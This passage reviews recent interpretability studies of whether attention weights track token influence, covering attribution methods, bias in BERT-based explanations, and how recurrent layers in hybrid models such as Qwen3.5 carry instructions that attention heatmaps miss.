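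A test by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* points in the same direction for rollout. They put an irrelevant story in front of a passage that answers a question, then subtracted the share of importance on the story from the share on the passage. Rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on four decoders, as expected from a bias toward early tokens. The figures warrant caution, because other methods score as high as 5.10 in the same comparison, although a difference between two shares of the same total can't exceed 1.

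Averaging over heads may discard useful information. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) treat the heads as separate features and use removal experiments to learn how much each should count. The resulting scores reliably match those from methods that need many removals for each text.

Xu and colleagues also train a classifier on the attention of every head to predict whether a language model's output used a given piece of a prompt, such as a user's question or a retrieved document. In one of their examples, the user's question determines a short, confident answer, while the model attends to a delimiter without using it. Gradient-based methods miss the question because the gradient of the answer's log-probability shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain. Methods based on untrained attention scores wrongly count the delimiter as used.

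The trained classifier was more accurate than seven existing methods. It did especially well when the prompt contained the same content twice, where leave-one-out (removing one piece at a time) fails. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 99.0 in separating used from unused pieces, compared with 54.0 to 68.8 for leave-one-out.

These successes show that attention weights contain more information about influence than a simple average of the heads reveals. They don't mean that a weight on a heatmap measures influence, because both methods need examples to learn which heads' attention correlates with actual use, and an ordinary heatmap lacks that information.

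### Tests on bidirectional encoders since 2025

Most of this recent evidence comes from decoders, whereas BERT is closer to the BiLSTM because its states contain context from both sides. Cunningham and Cirone expect contribution weights to work in encoders too, but they tested only decoders, as did Jin and colleagues. Feng and colleagues ran probes on BERT in 2025, but these measure how far information spreads, not whether attention weights track influence.

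*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines the measures that researchers usually compare attention with. It applies six attribution methods, including plain and integrated gradients, to classifiers built on BERT and on ModernBERT, a newer encoder. The methods can systematically favor certain positions or certain tokens, such as commas and full stops. In BERT, the position bias mostly appeared toward the end of the text, and the method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased. When an attention heatmap disagrees with one of these methods, the cause could therefore be the method's bias rather than an error in the heatmap.

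The most direct evidence about attention weights in text encoders still comes mostly from older work, namely Abnar and Zuidema's study of a small model, their brief test of DistilBERT, and comparisons by Neely and colleagues in which no two measures agreed well on DistilBERT. None of it settles how faithful the attention weights of a large bidirectional encoder are.

### Models that combine attention and recurrence

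Some recent language models bring back the recurrent path. These hybrids replace many of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a fixed-size state through the text, much as an LSTM carries its cell state. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. In Kimi K3, 69 of 93 layers are recurrent, according to Rizwan and colleagues, so an attention heatmap of that model could cover only the other 24.

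In a hybrid, one position can still influence another when no chain of attention weights connects them, because the recurrent layers also move information between positions. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) calculated how strongly each position draws on earlier ones in a purely recurrent, Mamba-type model. The model drew mostly on nearby tokens, the same tendency that Bahdanau and colleagues attributed to their recurrent encoder.

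*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separates the attention and recurrent paths in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After each model processed a context, the researchers erased either the keys and values stored for attention or the recurrent state, then gave the model the question.

The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items from a small dictionary or a list when they had only the stored keys and values, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state. However, they followed an instruction to answer in a particular language in 70% and 79% of cases with only the recurrent state, compared with 1% with only the keys and values. After being instructed to answer only in French, a model with only the keys and values replied in English to a greeting but correctly named French when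 asked which language it should use.

Erasing one of two memories that normally develop together could disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another, leaving both intact. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the dictionary entry from the first context in the language requested in the second.

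An instruction can control the language of a whole answer almost entirely through the recurrent state. Attention to the instruction's words alone produced the right language in only 1% of cases, so the attention weights on those words, whether large or small, would not show this influence.

Recurrence can also determine where attention goes. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a hybrid model looks up a dictionary entry. Copying the recurrent state of one group of layers from another prompt made the attention layer retrieve that prompt's entry in 99% of cases, so the recurrent layers had built the query. Copying the state of two other groups had no effect. *The Key Handoff* (2026) similarly finds that the outputs of recurrent layers carry information about what to look up to the attention layer that does the retrieval. A word may therefore influence the output by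 changing the weights on other words, as in the weight path of the BiLSTM.

How much a heatmap leaves out probably depends on the task. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that disabling attention did more harm than disabling the recurrent layers on questions that require retrieval, but the reverse was true for ordinary language modeling. Xu and colleagues' method, which uses only attention, was the most accurate on all four models they tested, but its lead was statistically significant only on the three transformers, not on the hybrid.
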